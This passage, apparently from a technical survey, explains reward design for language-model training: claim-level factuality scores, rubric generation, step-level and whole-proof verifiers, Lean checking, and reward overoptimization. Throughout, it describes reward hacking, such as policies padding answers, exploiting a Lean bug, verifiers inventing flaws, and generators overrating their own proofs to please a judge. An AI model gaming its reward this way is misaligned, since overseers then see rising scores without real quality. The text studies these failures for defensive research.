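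Two other designs change what the probability measures. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) identifies the tokens in a long reference that best reflect the quality of the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) measures how likely the model is to produce the reference given the policy's answer. An answer of 4.9 N·m should make a reference answer of 4.9 J likely, so different wording reduces the reward less. However, a valid proof that uses a different method from the reference may still make the reference proof unlikely, and the policy would get a low reward for correct work.

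### Checking claims against sources

A factual answer may have no reference answer to compare it with but still contain many claims that a source can confirm. In a claim-level reward, a model splits the answer into separate claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. A search system retrieves passages for each claim, and a judge decides whether they support it. Factual precision is the number of supported claims *S* divided by the total number of claims *N*.

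Precision alone favors saying little. A policy can raise it by dropping every claim it is unsure of, and one safe sentence earns a perfect score. A bonus for supported claims restores some incentive to give detail, for example:

$$r=\frac{S}{N}+\lambda\log(1+S)$$

The logarithm makes each extra claim worth less than the one before. The table applies this formula, with λ = 0.1, to three possible answers to the question about chest pain during exercise.

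| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two safe statements | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Full explanation | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 1.19 |
| The same, plus 20 true facts about heart anatomy | 40 | 38 | 0.95 | 1.32 |

With the bonus, the full explanation scores higher than the two safe statements, but the bonus also rewards padding with true, irrelevant facts. The reward therefore needs to measure relevance. If only claims that help answer the question count, the padded answer's score falls back to 1.19. Alternatively, a judge could compare the whole answer with the starting model's. Both options again rely on a judge's opinion of what is relevant.

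The method needs good sources and a lot of computation, since 16 answers with 20 claims each require 320 checks for one prompt. It measures whether the retrieved text supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. A recent or obscure fact may count as unsupported because the search missed it, and a mistaken source can support a false claim. Omissions don't lower precision, even if the answer leaves out the advice to get medical help. The method also doesn't check how claims fit together. A search could confirm the theorems cited in the proof that divides by *x* − *y*, but not that *x* and *y* differ.

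### Building criteria from text

Search results can also inform the rubric, as they did in DR Tulu. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a model research each prompt before writing its rubric. The model searches for relevant facts, requirements and common mistakes in several rounds, each building on earlier findings, then condenses the evidence into separate criteria. A judge scores the response 0 or 1 on each criterion, and the reward is the unweighted average.

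The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on 1,000 prompts per run, changing only the source of the rubrics. In some runs, the policy itself did the research and wrote the rubrics, repeating this for up to three rounds. ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench test research answers, while GPQA and MMLU-Pro test expert knowledge.

| Source of rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
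|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 69.9 | 39.4 | 50.8 | 73.8 |
| Existing benchmark rubrics | 73.2 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 74.8 |
| Gemini | 71.7 | 41.5 | 57.3 | 75.0 |
| The policy, first round | 70.2 | 39.2 | 57.0 | 77.5 |
| The policy, third round | 72.4 | 39.5 | 55.8 | 78.0 |

No source was best on every test. GPT-5's rubrics barely beat the existing ones on research answers. That comparison also varies who did the research, so it doesn't show how much searching helped. In DR Tulu's comparison of fixed rubrics, search added about one point.

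GPT-5's rubrics averaged 24 criteria of about five words each, and 96% of them contained a numerical threshold. Mei and colleagues call such rubrics verifiable, but an easily checked threshold can still be wrong. The best number of criteria depended on the task. Larger rubrics helped with research answers, while five to eight criteria worked best on expert knowledge.

Self-generated rubrics eventually became unreliable even with evidence gathering. In a stress test with a 30-billion-parameter model, the average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training failed completely in the fifth. The share of rewards at or near 0 or 1 rose from 5% in the second round to 20% in the third, one round before the score fell. The researchers propose stopping training when this share exceeds both 15% and twice its previous value. The same warning sign appeared in a 14-billion-parameter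 model, but two models are limited evidence for a general rule.

Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, use neither search nor a stronger model. In their method, POP, a single model reads an existing document, such as a medical article, and writes a question and a reference answer. It then writes up to 32 more answers without seeing the document. Using the document again, it writes up to five grading criteria, extracting the correct answer from the text if there is one. It grades every answer, and the best and worst form a DPO pair. The researchers drop pairs whose answers differ by more than 100 words, which limits how much training favors longer answers.

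POP raised a 7-billion-parameter base model's score on 500 HealthBench questions from 26.7 to 29.6. Further pre-training on the same documents gave 27.5, and fine-tuning on the model's own reference answers gave 25.9. The instruction-tuned version gained only 0.8 points on HealthBench, but 2.0 to 3.7 points on tests of creative writing and instruction following.

Using the document affected the grading less than selecting only the best and worst answers did. Huang and colleagues compared POP's rankings with those of GPT-4o-mini, a stronger but now dated model. The correlation was 0.34 when the model wrote its criteria with the document and 0.33 without it. When comparing only the best and worst answers, the two models agreed on which was better 85% of the time with the document and 82% without it. A document can show whether a medical fact is correct, but about 43% of the criteria concerned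 relevance or clarity, which the model still had to judge for itself.

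## Verifying proofs step by step

Checking the final answer doesn't work when the problem states the conclusion in advance. If the task is to prove that an equation has no further whole-number solutions, every attempt ends with that claim, whether or not the proof is valid, so the judge has to assess the reasoning.

### Rewarding outcomes and rewarding steps

An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is correct. A process reward model makes a separate estimate for each step, given the problem and the steps before it. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines them in essentially this form, where *x* is the problem, *y* the solution and *y*<sub>t</sub> its step number *t*:

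$$p=\mathrm{ORM}(x,y), \qquad p_t=\mathrm{PRM}(x,\,y_{<t},\,y_t)$$

Suppose a process reward model gives the steps of a four-step proof probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.20 and 0.95, and the third step is the unjustified division by *x* − *y*. The product of these probabilities, 0.18, reflects the error more clearly than their average, 0.78. The separate estimates also show where the proof went wrong, so training can penalize that step without penalizing the sound algebra before it.

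*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early comparison of process and outcome reward models. The researchers paid people to mark each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first error. This produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. They trained a process reward model on the labels and used it to choose the best of many solutions to each test problem, scoring each solution by the product of its step probabilities. The chosen solutions had the right final answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, solutions chosen this way were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

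Those two reward models were trained on different data, but a smaller experiment that used identical solutions also favored step labels, partly because final-answer labels mark a solution as correct even when bad reasoning led to the right answer. However, the researchers graded each selected solution only by its final answer, and they never used the reward model to train the policy. Their results show that step labels produce a better selector of answers, but not that they produce a good reward for proofs. A process reward model is learned and can make errors, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on its scores can exploit them.

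### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trains its verifier

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge that reads the whole proof, describes the problems it finds and then gives a single score. The judge doesn't need a label for each step because its written analysis is supposed to locate the errors.

The team collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematical experts scored a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or critical gap got 0. The verifier then learned through GRPO to predict these scores. If the expert score is *s* and the verifier's score is *s*′, its reward is

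$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)$$

The format term is 1 if the output contains both an evaluation and a score, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the experts give the proof with the unjustified division a 0. A verifier that also gives it a 0 earns the full reward, even if it criticizes a correct line on the second page and never mentions the division. The formula compares only the scores, so a verifier can invent flaws without losing any reward as long as the proof contains a real one.

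To prevent this, the researchers trained a meta-verifier to check the criticism. It reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis, and judges whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. Experts graded a set of analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those grades. Its own grade then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

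If the meta-verifier gives the invented criticism a 0, the verifier's reward drops from 1 to 0.

With this term, the average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted expert scores as accurately as before. But the quality scores came from the meta-verifier, whose grades had been used to train the verifier, so an expert's assessment would be stronger evidence of improvement.

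### Rewarding the proof and an honest assessment of it

The verifier's score could serve directly as the reward for the policy, which the paper calls the proof generator. But when the researchers asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the task. The generator writes a proof, followed by an analysis *Z* and a score *s*′ for its own work. The verifier gives the proof a score *s* and also grades the analysis. The reward is

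$$R = R_{\text{format}}\Bigl(0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,R_{\text{meta}}(Z)\Bigr)$$

For example, the verifier gives 0.5 to a proof with a minor gap. If the generator describes the gap accurately and also gives the proof 0.5, it earns 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38 for the proof and 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24 for the assessment, or 0.62 in total. The table applies the formula to this case and four others, with assumed grades for the analysis.

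| Response | Verifier's score | Self-score | Grade for analysis | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal gap, called complete | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Fatal gap, admitted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Minor gap, called complete | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Minor gap, admitted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Complete proof, called complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The generator gets a reward of up to 0.24 for admitting a fatal gap in its proof and up to another 0.76 for repairing the gap, so it does best by finding and fixing its errors before it answers.

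Strictly speaking, the formula rewards agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses the division by *x* − *y* and scores the proof 1, a generator that reports the flaw and scores itself 0 receives a reward of only 0.76, while one that calls the proof complete can receive 1.00.

### Replacing the human labels

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the verifier needs new labeled proofs to keep up. Each round of training therefore improved the verifier first, then started the generator from the verifier's parameters. The next verifier started from a model that combined both skills. Experts labeled proofs in the early rounds, with the verifier's analyses to help them. For the last two rounds, the researchers replaced the experts with an automatic procedure:

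1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of each proof.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the model makes several meta-assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm the problem.
3. If enough valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem survives, it gets a 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or out of the dataset.

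Running the verifier repeatedly helps catch errors that it detects only sometimes. If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent analyses will all miss it about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, the procedure labels proofs with that flaw correct, and the next verifier learns to accept them. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment.

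### Which results experts graded

For the hardest problems, the team ran a large search. The model wrote 64 proofs and analyzed each one 64 times. It then repeatedly took the 64 best proofs so far, paired each with eight analyses and wrote a revision for each pair. The search stopped after 16 rounds, or sooner if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

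| Competition | Result according to experts | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on a fifth | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12 solved, minor errors in the other | 98.3% (118 of 120) |

The best human score on that Putnam exam was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the generator typically identified real flaws in its own work. So on these 24 problems, the model's checks were a good guide to what experts would accept, even after the generator had trained against them.

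Two other results use grades from the model's own verifier. On 91 problems of Chinese high-school league difficulty, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects. On 31 problems from the 2024 olympiad shortlist, scores rose as the model revised its proofs up to seven times. The generator was trained to score well with this verifier and the other models were not, so the comparison favors DeepSeekMath-V2. The competition results are much better evidence, although they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

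### Training on verdicts alone

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the need for expert labels from the start. Four models wrote new proofs of olympiad and Putnam problems, reworded official solutions, or filled in key steps that the researchers had removed. Filling in steps tended to produce subtle gaps in otherwise sound proofs. Three models then gave five judgments on each proof, and the researchers kept only proofs on which all five agreed.

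People checked samples from 30 combinations of problem source, writing method and model. The researchers discarded any combination whose labels disagreed with the human ones too often. The remaining 18 averaged 94.3% agreement. The final dataset had 20,904 examples and took less than 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 for checking every proof. Requiring unanimity probably removes many borderline proofs, which are the most useful for training a verifier.

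The verifier's reward depended only on its final verdict. In some runs, the verifier began to repeat phrases or interrupt itself, but happened to reach the right verdict, so the whole text was rewarded. Once such outputs appeared, the verifier often degraded severely within five to ten updates. The researchers added a second model that looked for garbled writing and canceled the reward when it found any. It flagged 0.6% to 2.0% of outputs in one sampled stretch of training. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, it did not check whether the criticism was true, so a fluent analysis of an invented flaw still received full reward if the verdict was right.

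Response length also caused problems. Early in training, the verifier often accepted proofs in a few words but wrote long rejections. Standard GRPO averages within each response first, so if one response has 100 tokens and another has 900, each gets half of the update, and each token in the short one counts nine times as much. This drove the verifier toward almost empty analyses. Weighting all tokens equally gives the long response 90% of the update, which made the analyses longer and more repetitive. Yang and colleagues combined the two schemes, giving standard GRPO 60% of the weight and equal token weighting 40%. The long response then gets 66% of the update, and with this mix the length stayed stable.

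The 32-billion-parameter verifier correctly judged 82.4% of the 238 proofs in a test set, up from 72.5% before training. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 76.8%, but its results on three kinds of error imply that it rejected only about 57% of flawed proofs. A verifier that accepts about 43% of flawed proofs can still be useful for choosing among proofs, but using it as a reward would reinforce many bad ones.

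### Accepting only unanimous verdicts

Leading models have the same weakness on harder material. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (July 2026) had experts assess 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. The experts read each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first mistake, because the first mistake is often trivial and the fatal one comes later. The table shows how often models accepted valid and flawed proofs. The last column counts a rejection only if the model's reasons matched the experts'.

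| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 35.0% |

Newer models have replaced several of these. GPT-5.5 accepted some flawed proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. In 94 of those 95 rejections, it treated a conventional omission or harmless choice of notation as a serious error. On a matched set of doctoral-level problems, the models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting flawed ones, but they weren't clearly better judges overall.

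The team then trained its own verifier from a 35-billion-parameter model, using about 2,000 expert annotations. A meta-verifier compared each of the verifier's analyses with the expert's and set the reward based on how well they matched. This is easier than the task of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which has no expert analysis to compare against. The team's meta-verifier agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. The next table shows results on 94 held-out proofs as the researchers added components one by one. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), and all three metrics are calculated from the verdict alone.

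| Verifier | Valid accepted | Flawed rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Reward for the reasons too | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| Plus harder annotated proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| Plus repaired, now valid proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Plus unanimous acceptance | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 63.2 | 80.0 | 70.6 |

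Rewarding the verifier's reasons made its verdicts slightly more accurate. Adding repaired proofs helped far more, because most of the annotated proofs were flawed and the verifier had learned to reject too many proofs.

Under unanimous acceptance, the verifier checks a proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight checks do. If each check had independently accepted a valid proof 81.4% of the time, only 19% of valid proofs would have passed all eight. Instead, 79.4% passed, so the checks evidently tend to agree on a given proof. As a result, the extra checks reject few additional valid proofs, but they are also limited in how many flawed proofs they catch, and 15% of flawed proofs still passed.

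The test used only 94 proofs. The verifier's training data may also include other proofs of the same problems, so its accuracy on new problems could be lower. Kong and colleagues built the verifier to grade a benchmark and did not use it to train a policy.

### Labeling steps with Lean

An exact source of step labels would avoid both the expense of experts and the errors of model labelers. Earlier automatic methods label a step by continuing the solution from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer, but proofs often have no final answer to check. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026) instead uses Lean, a programming language and checker for formal proofs.

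A Claude model writes each step of a proof twice, once as an ordinary sentence and once in Lean. It gets no feedback from Lean while writing, because it would then fix the mistakes that the researchers want to collect. Lean then checks the formal steps in order. The sentences before the first failure are labeled "correct", and the failing one and all later ones are labeled "incorrect". In the running example, the formal step that cancels *x* − *y* needs a proof that *x* − *y* isn't zero, so the check would fail at the sentence that contains the mistake.

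A formal step can also fail because of its syntax. A second model reads the error message, tries one repair and decides whether the mathematics was at fault. The researchers kept 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labeled steps, and trained verifiers that read only the sentences. For a proof that contains an error, the verifier's reward is

$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{c}}R_{\text{i}} + 0.3\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{overall verdict correct}]$$

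where *R*<sub>c</sub> is the share of correct steps that it labels correct and *R*<sub>i</sub> the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Suppose steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are incorrect and the verifier flags only step 6. Then *R*<sub>c</sub> is 1, *R*<sub>i</sub> is 0.5, and the reward is 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65. Because the formula multiplies the two shares, labeling every step the same way earns nothing for the steps when a proof contains both kinds.

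The table compares 4-billion-parameter verifiers trained for the same number of updates on either LeanPRM's labels or the human labels of Lightman and colleagues. It also includes Claude Fable 5.1 without special training. The tests use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Verifier | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
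| Untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Human step labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| LeanPRM labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |

The human labels did better only on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those that Lightman's labelers read. LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same process as the training data, so the other four tests are better evidence. The practical gain was modest. When the verifier picked one of 16 proofs for each olympiad-level problem, its choice was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random pick.

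Lean checks formal steps exactly, but the resulting labels for the original sentences can be wrong. When Claude Opus 5 checked samples without seeing the labels, it disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labeled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect. The researchers then removed the types of failure that mostly came from the formalization, but Opus 5 still considered 26 of 60 flagged steps from the two largest remaining types sound. The comparison also doesn't show whether the gain came from Lean or from training on proofs, because no verifier was trained on the same proofs with a language model's labels. Using these verifiers as reward models is still future work.

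### What a formal checker leaves to judgment

If the policy writes the whole proof in Lean, Lean accepts or rejects it regardless of length, so no learned judge has to follow the argument. The main obstacle used to be the labor of translating proofs into a formal language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's models produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

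Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether that statement matches the intended problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> never equals *c*<sup>n</sup>. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so setting *a*, *b* and *c* to zero refutes it.

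A false statement wastes training time, because no proof of it can pass. An accidentally easy one is more harmful, because the policy earns full reward for proving something trivial. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how Aristotle, an AI system for formal proofs, resolved a version of Erdős Problem 124 that was weaker than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the trivial proof appeared. The paper's automatic checks of 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the checks certified a defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions.

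Language models cannot yet reliably check whether the formal version of a problem matches the informal one. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. This makes it useful for deciding which problems an expert should read first.

A policy can also exploit the checking software. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three supposed proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean, that passed only because of a bug that Lean's developers have since fixed. The slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, present a tool called Comparator as one safeguard. Comparator starts from a file that contains the statement and leaves blanks for the solver to fill, and it restricts which axioms a proof may use.

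The matching problem remains open in the most ambitious recent work. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and Xena reports that the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Axiom Math's formal classification of the finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November Buzzard had not yet met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that a proof exists, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor advise mathematicians to learn to read formal statements even if a model writes all the code.

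Formal checking gives even less information about a proof in ordinary prose. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that a model translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until it passes. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The formal theorem can still be correct. But if the policy were rewarded for a prose proof whenever its translation passed Lean, the policy could leave out a required case, such as *x* = *y*, the translator could supply it, and the flawed proof would receive the full reward.

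## How training raises a judge's score without raising quality

A flawed proof can get full marks by luck if a translator supplies its missing case. Training then makes the model more likely to write such proofs, because the update depends only on the score, not on whether the proof is correct.

### Selecting for a score selects for its errors

Suppose a judge's score is the answer's true quality *X* plus an independent error *Z*. The highest scores then tend to go to answers that are both good and overrated, so picking the top scorer selects for error as well as quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the split. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of an answer with score *s* is

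$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid s]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\bigl(s-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\bigr)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Suppose the policy writes 16 proofs and the judge's score for each is its quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score averages about 2.5, but half of that is error, so the chosen proof's quality averages 1.25. The quality of the best proof among the 16 averages 1.77. With 1,000 proofs, the highest score averages about 4.6 and the chosen proof's quality about 2.3. Halving the standard deviation of the judge's error raises quality's share of the highest score from one half to four fifths.

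In this simple case, quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. Quality falls only if the judge's errors get worse on the kinds of answers that training favors. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, so the judge may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that strong optimization pushes the policy toward answers that were rare in the judge's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

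### The curves from 2022

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as optimization continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of them to train scalar judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each judge, using both reinforcement learning (PPO with no KL penalty) and best-of-*n*. In best-of-*n*, the policy isn't trained. It writes *n* answers and the judge picks one.

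Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, and *R* the gain in gold score. The results fit two curves:

$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the judge's errors reduce that gain as the policy moves away from its starting point. Each method has its own α and β, which depend on the judge. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The table uses the best-of-*n* curve with illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

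| Answers to choose from | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The judge's score keeps rising down the table, but with best-of-*n*, quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, quality peaks at *d* = *e*<sup>α/β − 1</sup>. The team chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

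Larger judges had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at any given distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. They calculated that replacing the judge with a freshly trained one at each of *k* stages would add β*d* log *k* to the gain, but they did not test this.

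These experiments used GPT-3 models and are now mainly of historical interest, but later work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not remove the decline.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an example from legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of GRPO training, the model's proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a set of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was below 0.01. Training logs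 often give this figure per token, so it may not be comparable with Gao's distances, but it fits Gao's 2022 warning that a small, well-aimed change can substantially alter a policy's behavior.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one by treating training as a selection problem. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the policy picks one answer using a judge trained on *M* comparisons.

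The best of *N* independent draws is, on average, about σ√(2 log *N*) above the mean, so the gain depends on how many answers the policy can effectively choose from. A KL budget of *K* allows it to choose from roughly *e*<sup>K</sup>. The data impose a second limit, because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and only a fraction *p* of those are relevant to any one prompt. The gain therefore cannot exceed

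$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Suppose σ is 1 and *p* is 0.01. With a generous KL budget, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.17, and ten times as many raise the limit only to 4.69. The extra data justify increasing *K* only from 8.7 to 11.0. If *K* is 2, the limit is 2.0, and collecting more comparisons doesn't raise it.

This formula explains why gains level off, but not why they reverse. Aouad and colleagues prove that an ideal judge, which makes the best possible estimate from the data, gets within a constant factor of the limit at any KL budget. Optimizing further against that judge is wasted effort, but it doesn't lower quality. The decline in Gao's curves occurs only if the judge systematically overrates some answers.

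The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator and scalar judges of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had them choose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest gold score each judge reached at any number of answers. For the smallest judge, a curve based on √(log *M*) fit these peaks with an *R*² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √*M* and 0.571 for *M* itself. With clean labels, the √(log *M*) curve had an *R*² of 0.97 to 0.99 across all three judge sizes. When random noise flipped a third of the labels in runs with the two smaller judges, its *R*² was about 0.95 to 0.96.

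The data clearly show diminishing returns, but they barely distinguish √(log *M*) from log *M*. With the smallest judge, log *M* scored 0.990, and it scored slightly higher than √(log *M*) when that judge's labels were noisy. Larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two up to 1,000, so variety may account for some of the improvement. The gold scores weren't normally distributed in the four prompts the researchers examined, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on normality. However, the researchers only selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

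### A pass rate of 94% and an accuracy of 20%

In all of these experiments except the legal one, the gold evaluator was also a model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) extends this work to generative judges, using creative writing, which has no answer key either. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used school mathematics so that a program could check every answer.

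A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, then scored its own answers without seeing the correct result. Accepted and rejected answers to the same question formed DPO pairs, and the procedure ran twice. The policy had to reply in a fixed format with its reasoning mode turned off, which kept its accuracy low on problems it could otherwise solve. The gold evaluator was an exact-match check on 1,319 test questions.

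Averaged over three runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The pass rate *p* depends on three quantities: the accuracy *a*, the true-positive rate *t* (the share of correct answers that the judge accepts) and the false-positive rate *f*:

$$p=a\,t+(1-a)\,f$$

Subtracting *a* gives the gap between the pass rate and the truth:

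$$p-a=(1-a)\,f-a\,(1-t)$$

In one of the runs, the share of correct answers that the judge accepted (*t*) was 0.964 before training and 0.965 after, while the share of wrong answers it accepted (*f*) rose from 0.651 to 0.906. With an accuracy of 0.20, the pass rate after training is 0.20 × 0.965 + 0.80 × 0.906, or about 0.92, which is 0.72 higher than the accuracy. Nearly all of the increase in the pass rate came from wrong answers that the judge now accepted.

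The answers themselves had changed. Zhou used a frozen copy of the original judge on a subset of 128 questions, and its false-positive rate still rose from 0.65 to 0.89. Padding does not explain the rise, because the newly accepted wrong answers were shorter on average. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors. Rewarding exact matches instead of the judge's verdicts left the gap almost unchanged and raised accuracy by about three points, which suggests that the judge, not DPO, was the cause.

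A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − *a*. If a policy is usually right, hacking can therefore produce only a small gap, as the table shows. The limits are calculated from the accuracy before training.

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8B, mathematics, no reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
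| 4B, mathematics, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

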